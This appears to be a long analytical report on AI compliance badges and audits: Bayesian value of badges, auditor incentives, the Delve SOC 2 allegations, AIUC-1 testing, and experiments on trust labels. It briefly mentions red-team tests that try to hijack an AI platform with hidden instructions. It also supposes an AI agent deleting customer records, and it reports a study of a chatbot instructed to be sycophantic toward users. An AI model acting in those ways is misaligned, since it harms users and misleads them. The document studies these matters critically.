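This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. With g as the share of good vendors that hold the badge and b as the share of bad ones, the chance that a vendor with a badge is good is 0.6g / (0.6g + 0.4b). The result depends on both shares:

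| Good vendors with the badge | Bad vendors with the badge | Chance that a vendor with the badge is good | Chance that a vendor without it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 95% | 20% | 88% | 9% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | 79% |

In the first row, most vendors have the badge, so lacking it is much stronger evidence than having it. A buyer can reasonably be suspicious of a vendor without the badge and still not think much better of the rest.

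The last row is a case of adverse selection, in which worse vendors are more likely to seek or display a badge. This can happen when good vendors rely on their reputation and bad ones need a badge to reassure customers, as happened with the website privacy seal TRUSTe. In that case, the badge is a reason for a buyer to trust the vendor less.

### When a badge stops a buyer from checking

Suppose a bad product would cost the buyer 50,000 and a 10,000 check would reliably expose it. The check is worth paying for if the buyer thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the product is bad.

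With the weak badge in the first row, the buyer should believe the vendor is 64% likely to be good. The expected loss without a check is about 18,000, so the buyer should spend the 10,000 on a check. A buyer who takes the badge to mean that the vendor is 95% likely to be good will expect a loss of only 2,500 and skip the check. That mistake is easy to make because "95% of good vendors have this badge" sounds much like "95% of vendors with this badge are good".

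The buyer would have been better off if the badge did not exist, even though it is genuine and slightly informative. Without it, the buyer would have started from 60%, made the check and paid 10,000, rather than facing an average loss of 18,000.

Buyers can sometimes reasonably skip a check. If only 20% of bad vendors hold the badge, a buyer who sees it can correctly estimate an 88% chance that the product is good, and the expected loss of about 6,000 is less than the cost of checking. To justify skipping the check, the badge must raise the buyer's estimate from 60% to at least 80%, which requires good vendors to be at least 2.7 times as likely as bad ones to hold it. If 95% of good vendors have the badge, no more than about 36% of bad vendors can have it.

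Buyers who skip checks may also make the badge less reliable for everyone else. Customers' checks are one way false claims come to light, so when fewer customers check, bad vendors are less likely to be caught and more of them find it worthwhile to make the claim. Buyers may keep trusting the badge for some time after it has lost its value.

### The case for compliance marketing

There is a good case for compliance marketing when badges are expensive for weak vendors to earn and an outside body verifies them. A vendor that prepares now for the AI Act's high-risk rules pays for documentation, testing and human oversight well before December 2027, while its rivals can wait. It recovers that money sooner if customers can see that it has prepared and prefer it for that reason. Advertising shows them this, so banning vendors from mentioning certificates would reduce the reward for complying early.

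When buyers reward proven quality, good practice can spread to other firms. MIT lecture notes describe the "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. If firms can prove their quality cheaply, the best one does so. Buyers then assume that the silent firms are worse than average, which gives the next best a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. A vendor that lost a contract because it had no certificate might improve its procedures to get one.

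Verification can also save money. If 100 customers would each spend 10,000 verifying the same thing, one audit that costs the vendor 200,000 saves 800,000 in total, as long as the auditor checks what the customers care about.

Evidence for this comes from ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management that works much like ISO 42001. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examines thousands of American factories and finds that the standard attracted companies with better environmental performance, which then improved further. Earlier studies of programmes without outside verification, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care, had not found this. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) studied 7,899 American factories and found that those farther from their likely buyers, who would find it hardest to inspect them, were more inclined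 to get the certificate. Certified factories were also more likely to have a working environmental management system, so buyers could learn something from the certificate.

The defence has weak points. The results in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* varied a lot in size and significance with the comparison group and the measure of performance. An outside certifier may also be lenient. In *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, Mahenc (2015) uses a model to show that a certifier's incentive to mislead grows with the weight it puts on revenue.

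Buyers must also reward strong proof more than weak proof, or vendors will choose the cheapest badge. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. Some read that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences. Neither claim made much difference to their trust. A company's purchasing department may be more discriminating than members of the public making an imaginary investment.

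### What evidence would tell the two cases apart

Both cases are consistent with the same theory, and they differ over facts that researchers could measure:

| Measurement | If badges inform buyers | If badges inflate perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of vendors with and without the badge | Vendors with it do clearly better in independent tests | They do about the same, or worse |
| Change after certification | They improve faster than similar vendors without it | They change little |
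| Audits | Weak applicants fail, or pay much more to pass | Nearly all pass at a similar cost |
| Buyers' checks | Buyers check less only when the badge is a reliable guide | Buyers check less whatever the badge is worth |
| False claims | Vendors that make them are often caught and lose by it | They rarely are |

Whether certified vendors perform better depends on which vendors researchers compare them with. A researcher reporting to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, found that factories with poor records for their industry were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, but that these factories were outperforming the other plants in their own firms. The certificate would mislead a buyer choosing between suppliers in one industry, though a firm's head office could reasonably use it to identify its better plants.

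Researchers could make these comparisons because American factories above a certain size and level of waste must report their toxic releases to the government, whether or not they hold a certificate. Buyers of AI have no equally broad record of errors. For hiring tools, researchers could run certified and uncertified products on the same past applications and compare the rankings with how the people hired later performed. They would also need some way to judge the applicants whom employers rejected.

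## Who issues the certificates and who pays for them

A certificate can separate good vendors from bad ones only if auditors are willing to fail the bad ones. In most schemes AI vendors cite, the vendor chooses the auditor and pays its fee, so an auditor who fails a vendor may lose a customer.

### From the vendor to the buyer

The process usually starts when a large customer asks for proof of security. Constantin reported that Scytale, which sells compliance software, used billboards and an LED truck around New York's Tech Week in June 2026 to tell start-ups that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and that they didn't have it.

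A start-up that wants a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate often buys compliance software first. The software collects evidence, such as screenshots and system settings, supplies template policies, and tracks which controls still lack evidence. An accounting firm then examines the start-up for the SOC 2 report, or a certification body examines it for the ISO 42001 certificate. The start-up displays the result on its website, often on a "trust page" that the software company hosts.

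| Party | Who pays it | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | Its customers | Sales, and penalties if its claims mislead |
| Compliance-software company | The vendor | Sales; it needs no licence |
| Accounting firm (SOC 2) | The vendor, directly or through a package | Its state licence |
| Certification body (ISO 42001) | The vendor | Its accreditation |
| Accreditation body | The certifiers it approves | Official and international recognition |
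| Buyer | Nobody | Whatever a bad product costs it |

In the United States, state boards of accountancy license accounting firms. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 but cannot revoke a firm's licence. A firm can hold a licence without joining the AICPA, according to SOC2Auditors, an online guide to these firms.

The institute's main check on quality is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. A firm that writes SOC 2 reports must go through the fuller version, which covers its whole system of quality control and a sample of its engagements. But the firm has a say in who examines it, and the institute's guidance covers the questions it should ask when selecting a reviewer (AICPA, 2026).

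Accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers that issue ISO certificates. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. Certifiers can sell ISO certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

Auditors have a second reason to be lenient when compliance software companies refer clients to them. Suppose a software company sends an auditor 300 clients a year, who pay $3,000 each. If the auditor fails one client and that client leaves, the auditor loses $3,000, but if the software company then starts sending its clients to a more lenient auditor, the loss is $900,000 a year.

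### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company sold software that would use AI agents to gather evidence and write reports, and it promised to get customers through SOC 2 and similar schemes in days. It went through Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, in 2024 and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation.

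In December 2025 a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email with a spreadsheet linking to audit reports, which the sender claimed were identical. According to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article for the business magazine Inc., Kaushik confirmed the leak a few days later but assured clients that it did not make their reports invalid.

DeepDelver (2026) published the full accusations on 18 March 2026 in *Delve*, a Substack post. The pseudonymous author claimed to work for one of those clients and to have compared notes with employees of others. The central allegation was that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before anyone had independently reviewed the evidence, and that the audit firms merely signed. AICPA rules require the accountant to design the tests and reach the conclusions. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve promised American auditors but sent nearly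 all clients to two firms that operated from India behind US addresses.

According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files contained the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors, with the client's name, logo and signature changed. Captain Compliance also says that none of the 259 Type II reports recorded a security incident, a change of staff or a customer's departure during the period it covered. The company sells privacy software and promotes one of Delve's rivals, so it had something to gain from the story.

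The Type II figure is harder to explain than the shared wording. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of a recordable incident, the chance that all 259 had none would be about two in a million. Start-ups also rarely go for months without hiring or losing anybody. There may still be an innocent explanation. Captain Compliance calls the leaked files drafts, and a draft might show "none" until somebody fills in the real answer. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports would show whether that happened.

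DeepDelver's account of being a customer is easier to assess because some of it reflects badly on the author's own side. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. When the author's company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if Delve had spent the whole $6,000 on the penetration test, it would have paid $30 an hour.

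The author's company could publish a trust page as soon as it logged in. The page listed data recovery exercises the company never carried out, and it helped the company close deals. The platform also offered ready-made board minutes and a list of ten default risks. Staff knew Delve's template policies were inaccurate, but the company adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. On this account, the client was partly a victim and partly a beneficiary. It wanted a report to show customers, and an auditor who asked difficult questions would have delayed that report.

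### Delve's reply and the break with Y Combinator

Delve wrote in its 20 March *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently, and that customers can pick their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. It called the minutes and policies starting points for customers to edit, and argued that reports overlap because most compliance platforms use a fixed set of controls.

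The last point is partly right, because two companies that use the same cloud provider and the same list of controls will have similar reports, but it doesn't explain identical test results. Delve's reply also leaves the main question open, because in the process it describes, a draft report that customers can edit exists before the auditors test anything. Clients are supposed to write the description of their own systems, so a draft containing only that would be normal, but one that already contained the auditor's conclusions would break the rules. Records of who wrote each part of a report, and when, could show what the draft contained before testing.

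Several of Delve's customers had already reacted or soon did. Sherry reports that Lovable, which makes a tool for building apps, had left Delve for a competitor in late 2025. Bland, whose AI agents make phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its material. Wispr Flow announced an internal audit and admitted to gaps between its policies and its practices. This admission is the closest thing to direct evidence of whether customers followed their own policies, but it covers only one company, and such gaps can exist even after an honest audit.

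In a second post at the end of March, DeepDelver accused Delve of copying another start-up's open-source software without credit. Kaushik replied that the licence allowed commercial use. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory within days, as The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) confirmed. Captain Compliance quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, told members that he had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar described the split as "parting ways". Because it followed the accusation about the software, the split is weak evidence about the audits.

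The founders' fullest statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, is from early April. In it, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and stopped all automation that touched audit work. Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had posed as a customer, stolen company data and used it for a smear campaign. He said the evidence had criminal origins but did not mention a complaint to the police.

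Kaushik's two arguments are in tension. He said the spreadsheet was Delve's own and had been stolen from its systems, which confirmed that it was real. It could be accurate despite the theft, though a hostile source could still quote it selectively.

### What courts and accountants have done

Captain Compliance wrote in April 2026 that no regulator was confirmed to have acted against Delve. A civil lawsuit arose from an unrelated hacking case. In late March, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects software to AI models. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed the breach.

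LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In an amended complaint of 5 April, two plaintiffs suing Mercor in a federal court in Texas also named Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants. According to ComplianceHub, a trade website, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that LiteLLM displayed the resulting credentials to users such as Mercor. The website states that no court had found any of the defendants liable. Causation is also a problem for the plaintiffs because Mercor was not a Delve customer, and even an honest audit might not have kept the attackers out of LiteLLM.

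The accountants' institute has addressed the wider problem without naming Delve. Its magazine warned about "fast and easy" SOC reports on 1 February 2026, before the Substack post. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Carl Mayes, the institute's vice president for ethics, complains that some firms rely "too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". According to the article, engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. If a court or a state board found that the leaked reports were final and that the auditors had worked that way, Delve's point about common templates would not help those auditors.

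The institute also changed how reviewers look for copying. A copied report can look normal by itself, so the institute told peer reviewers in a May alert that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look too short, the reviewer should pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them. The institute's staff also planned to contact review leaders early, starting on 1 June. A firm that does badly may have to revise its quality management or let an outsider examine its past work, but only a state board can stop it from practising.

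### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Delve allegations concern one company, and nobody has tested them in court. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence that changing how auditors are paid changes audit results. The state's pollution regulator requires many factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

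Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the regulator's help. They drew 233 of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
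- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where one would expect invented readings to fall. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to give a plant a false pass. The plants they audited then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

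The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Central payment might achieve little without the back-checks. Random assignment might matter less for an auditor with a valuable reputation than for the small firms that audited these plants.

Two conditions also made the reform easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI. A second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney, whereas two auditors may disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair. Gujarat's regulator also received the reports and could punish plants, including by closing them, so an honest audit had consequences, while a SOC 2 report goes to customers, who may never read it.

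The closest equivalent in the accountants' programme is the new comparison of several reports. This check is weaker than the one in Gujarat because the reviewer reads the auditor's files but does not recheck the vendor's systems. Convincing fake screenshots that differ for each client could pass.

### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop the tool or has a financial interest in the vendor, but the vendor or employer may choose and pay the auditor. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool that selects men twice as often as women can satisfy it as long as the employer publishes the figures,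 though the employer may be breaking discrimination law.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some use no automated tool, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which each employer decides for itself. An employer with an embarrassing audit result therefore has a reason to conclude that its tool is not covered. If employers do this, the published audits will look better than the average audit.

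The city's own checks have been weak. The department responsible looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the New York State Comptroller (2025) reviewed the department's work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, its auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The gap resembles the one in Gujarat, although a potential case is weaker evidence than a repeated measurement.

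Vendors were advertising bias audits before any law required them. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on bias and fairness. The auditor was ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and HireVue was its client. The audit itself may have been sound, but Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that it covered only ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, while HireVue publicised it as a verdict on its products in general.

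### Newer schemes

Some companies that sell compliance software also own the accounting firm that audits their customers. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes one such company, whose customers reportedly finish up to 60% faster. The auditor doesn't depend on referrals from another company, and it could lose its licence. But the same group earns money from preparing clients for the audit and from judging the result, so a buyer has to trust that the two departments are kept separate.

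Notified bodies under the EU AI Act will have stricter supervision, because a member state can withdraw their designation. Providers of biometric systems will still normally choose and pay their own notified body. If the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place, so the vendor can't choose who assesses it.

The fastest-growing private scheme for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) is AIUC-1, run by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit for it, credits the standard to a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC certified Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, in May 2026 after an assessment by Schellman.

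The scheme's advantage over ISO 42001 is that the assessors test a product. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that its AI platform, aIQ Capture, had been through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts and to hijack it with hidden instructions. A buyer can learn a lot from such tests if KPMG shares the results, but cannot tell from the number of tests alone how many the platform failed or how many failures AIUC would have accepted.

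Clients still pay for the audit, which Schellman offers alongside ISO 42001. Oversight of the auditors is in some ways less independent. With ISO 42001, separate organisations write the standard, issue the certificate and accredit the issuer, whereas AIUC publishes its standard, awards the certificate and authorises the assessors itself. Sensiba had only provisional approval as an assessor until Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. This trial period is some safeguard, but AIUC's income grows with the number of certificates.

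On 19 October 2026 the AICPA partnered with AIUC on an AI assurance certification. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive and independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026), so a buyer could see in one place how a vendor protects data and how its agent behaves in testing.

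The partnership could improve the checking, because an accounting firm that signs a SOC 2 report answers to its state board and to peer review. The benefit for the AI part depends on the reviewers, since an accountant can recognise five identical risk assessments but may not know whether 900 attacks on an AI agent were difficult ones. The vendor will still pay for the assessment, and the institute will promote a service its members sell while policing the quality of their work, as it already does with SOC 2.

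Vendors quickly used the new certificate in their marketing. In November the finance-software company BlackLine advertised itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn it, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Fieldguide had claimed to be first in audit and advisory, and KPMG first among the Big Four accounting firms. A company can be first if it defines its category narrowly enough, and being first is not evidence of a better test result.

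The insurance AIUC arranges for losses caused by AI agents is the part of its business that could change the incentives most. An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent deletes a customer's records loses money on lenient certificates, while an auditor who only collects a fee does not. For this to work, the party that sets the standard has to bear a real share of the losses, and vendors have to buy the cover. If a vendor takes the certificate without the insurance, AIUC earns its fee and the customer bears the loss.

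## Whether compliance labels make AI seem safer

Vendors that pay for certificates expect buyers to react to them. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether they do by showing people AI systems with labels or certificates and asking what they think. Most participants were members of the public answering online questionnaires, so the results are a better guide to consumers than to company purchasing departments.

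The studies measure several outcomes:

- Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a numbered scale.
- Perceived safety is how safe people judge a system to be, for instance how likely they think it is to make a harmful mistake.
- Behaviour is what people do, such as following the system's advice, investing money through it or buying it.

A label can change how much customers trust an AI product without changing how safe or accurate they think it is. A customer who sees a label for encrypted recordings on a voice assistant may trust the assistant more and still expect it to mishear orders. Most of the studies measure stated trust, and few measure perceived safety directly.

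No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of telling people that an AI system complies with a named law, such as the EU AI Act. The closest experiments test general certificates, graded ratings or words such as "trustworthy".

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people, a sample matched to the Swiss census by age and gender. Each participant chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and a high-stakes one, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services, and rated both systems again, knowing that each held the label.

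| Average rating (0–100) | Without the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which they call small to medium. These figures measure the average change relative to how much the changes varied from person to person. Relative to the variation in people's first ratings, the largest gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is the fairer figure to compare with experiments that use separate groups.

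Everyone in the survey saw the label, so there was no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing it. Some participants might have given a higher rating the second time anyway, and others may have guessed that the researchers expected an increase. Participants had also just read about the label's criteria, which is more than most people learn from a logo on a website.

The Digital Trust Label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Its reliability criteria cover things like keeping the service running, and some of the 12 people the researchers interviewed complained that it left out accuracy. They warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". In the researchers' separate survey, 81% of participants preferred an AI system with a label to one without, but only 55% agreed that the Digital Trust Label addressed their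 concerns.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label showing how far the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Because the criteria come from an official body, the label is closer to a compliance claim than most, but Pfeuffer did not present it as evidence that a product met a law.

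Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the light went from red to yellow to green. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a better light. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. People who knew more about AI rated green products higher and red products lower than other participants did.

Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random and set no thresholds for them, so a green light contained no information about a real product. Participants still had good reason to trust green products more, because the instructions told them that green meant highly trustworthy. The experiment shows that people can follow a graded label when someone explains it, but not whether they trusted the green products too much.

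### Experiments in which labels made little difference

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) tested trust seals for AI systems in an online study and generally found no effect on trust. However, participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal also trusted the AI system more. Trust in institutions could not be randomly assigned, so part of this link may come from some people being more trusting in general. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it least.

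In the investment experiment by Tausch and colleagues, each participant saw only one adviser and decided how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance to let it invest.

| Adviser | People | Trust (1–5) | Dependability (1–7) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information on quality checks | 129 | 3.16 | 4.43 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV, a German testing body | 130 | 3.06 | 4.45 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
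| AI, mathematically verified | 133 | 3.04 | 4.41 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 4.72 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust was slightly lower for the certified AI than for the AI without information, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the published averages and spreads, a true gain of more than about 0.1 points on the five-point scale is unlikely. An effect as large as the one in the Swiss survey would have been about 0.25 points, so the small sample does not explain why the certificate had no effect on trust.

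The mathematical proof did raise one rating, which was how well people felt they understood the adviser. Those who read about the proof averaged 3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for those who read nothing about quality. The description they read was short and told them little about how the adviser chose investments. Someone who feels better informed might check less, although Tausch and colleagues did not test that.

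### Why the results differ

In the Swiss survey and in Pfeuffer's experiment, the same people rated systems with and without a label. The label was the obvious difference, so people were likely to react to it. Participants in the investment experiment could not make that comparison. A purchasing manager comparing five vendors' websites is in a similar position to the Swiss participants. An employee whose company supplies a single tool is more like the investors, and may ignore the badge on the tool's login page.

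The wording also differed, because Tausch and colleagues told participants that TÜV's certification showed that the AI met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but added that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Few advertisements contain such a caution. It may have cancelled out an effect that the certificate would otherwise have had, but the experiment did not test this, since no group saw the certificate without the caution.

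Another explanation is that labels help only when people have doubts. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Adam and colleagues, which found that seals raised trust in websites only until the sites seemed trustworthy enough. The Swiss results fit this pattern, since the gains were larger for high-stakes uses, which people trusted less to begin with. But ratings that start at 67 out of 100 also have less room to rise than ratings that start at 49.

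Who issues a label also matters, at least to people who think about it. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. Many wanted a central, official or independent body to issue such labels, but they struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias, for example that someone might bribe the issuer or trick the labelling system. Others preferred a public method they could run themselves, so they could check whether it worked.

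These interviews help explain why people might accept or reject a label, but they don't show how many would. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and five of the 16 participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. The answers suggest that a label's effect depends on what people believe about its issuer, and those beliefs may be wrong. One interviewee in the Swiss study wanted a non-governmental organisation "without any vested interest" to award labels. Someone who expects that arrangement might trust an ISO 42001 certificate less after learning that the vendor chose and paid the certifier.

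### The words "trustworthy" and "reliable"

Vendors often describe their systems with adjectives instead of naming a certificate. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) compared two such words in an online experiment with 478 people, of whom 241 read guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and 237 read guidelines for "reliable AI". Both groups then read three stories about AI that helps a driver plan a route, park or steer, which were identical except for the key word.

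The two groups were about equally confident about driving with the AI, at 3.42 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable". This confidence rating is one of the few measures in the literature that comes close to perceived safety. The groups also held the AI equally responsible and did not differ in general trust or intention to use it.

Two of eight further questions did show a difference. People who read "trustworthy" were more likely to agree that car AI cares about their well-being, with odds of a more favourable answer about 1.6 times as high as in the other group. They were also more likely to expect it to be easy to learn to use, with odds about 1.4 times as high. The second result is weak, because with eight questions there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will pass the usual test of significance by luck. The first is stronger statistically, but these participants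 had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI should "care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating that.

Dorsch and Deroy's experiment had no control group that read neither "trustworthy" nor "reliable", so both words might have raised confidence by the same amount, or neither might have raised it at all. A vendor can learn from the results that "trustworthy" sells no better than "reliable", but they don't show whether either word makes a car seem safer, which a regulator would need to know.

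### From trust to behaviour

People who say they trust a system do not always rely on it more. In the investment experiment, stated trust explained about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. Average investment was about €2,800 higher with the certificate and about €4,300 higher with the mathematical proof, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Amounts varied so much between people that the certificate could still have a real effect of up to about €10,000.

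Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing, since the median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified adviser even though trust was no higher. The present figures are not enough to establish this. The money was also imaginary, so participants lost nothing by investing carelessly.

Half of the same participants read that the investment had gained 10% a year, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about the gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those who read about the loss rated it at 3.42, although the text said market conditions were part of the reason. This single result affected people's opinions far more than a certificate or a proof did.

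*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using the system, people trusted a certified version more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported being less vigilant with it (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most.

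Trust before use rose more than the investment experiment would suggest. The caution in the investment text could explain the difference. So could the tasks, since people in one study were about to perform a medical-style task, while those in the other only imagined an inheritance. Vigilance fell by about 5%, which is the most direct sign in these studies that a certificate may make people less careful. But vigilance was also a rating, and people gave it before they had a chance to overlook an error.

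OwnYourAI also reports that when the system was unreliable, people with the certified version followed its correct advice more often. This is a benefit only if they did not follow its wrong advice more often too, since someone who accepted every suggestion would score perfectly on this measure. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one did, and that disappointment reduced their trust. A certificate may therefore help a vendor with a poor product win customers but leave them more disappointed.

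An experiment with warning labels, the opposite of compliance labels, is the best evidence that people's opinions of an AI system can change without much change in its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic, treating whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

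One group saw no banner above the chat. Another read only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not clearly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

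The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These reductions are not statistically significant, but they are close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 would be too small to matter, but the data are compatible with a reduction in this belief of about 0.2. The longer warning does appear to have had no useful effect on making amends, since the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.09.

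A label that raises trust may not work like a warning that lowers it, but the experiment is still a reason not to use trust ratings as a measure of behaviour. If a compliance badge raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, an employer could not conclude from that alone whether its recruiters would accept more of a hiring tool's bad rankings.

### Reading more into a mark than it covers

People can also react to a mark because they misunderstand it. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers who saw it expected better products, which Houston and Taylor called an expectation gap. Other early studies of web seals found that people commonly relied on them too much and misinterpreted them, as many also do with privacy policies.

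The WebTrust result makes it plausible that employers misread ISO 42001 certificates in the same way, but it comes from the early years of online shopping, when buyers had less experience with online shops and seals. It also concerns what people thought a seal covered, while most of the AI experiments asked only how much people trusted a system.

In the Swiss interviews, 11 of the 12 participants said the label's security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said so of "fair user interaction". That category requires, among other things, that the service does not set different prices for people based on their data. Someone who sees "fair" on a hiring tool might instead expect men and women to have an equal chance of an interview.

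Fischer and colleagues found confusion even among people who used AI at work. Their label included a score for robustness, meaning how well a model copes with inputs that someone has altered to fool it. One participant took a good score to mean that the model rarely makes things up, a reassuring conclusion that the test did not support, even though the label was accurate.

People may also assume that official safeguards cover AI products without a label. According to Pfeuffer, earlier research shows that people often wrongly believe that safeguards like the Commission's criteria already apply to AI in areas such as healthcare and personnel management. In her own experiment, products without a label received about the same ratings as products with a yellow light. Buyers who assume that every product has been checked will trust unlabelled ones too much, so a badge may add little to their trust.

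### How to tell whether perception is inflated

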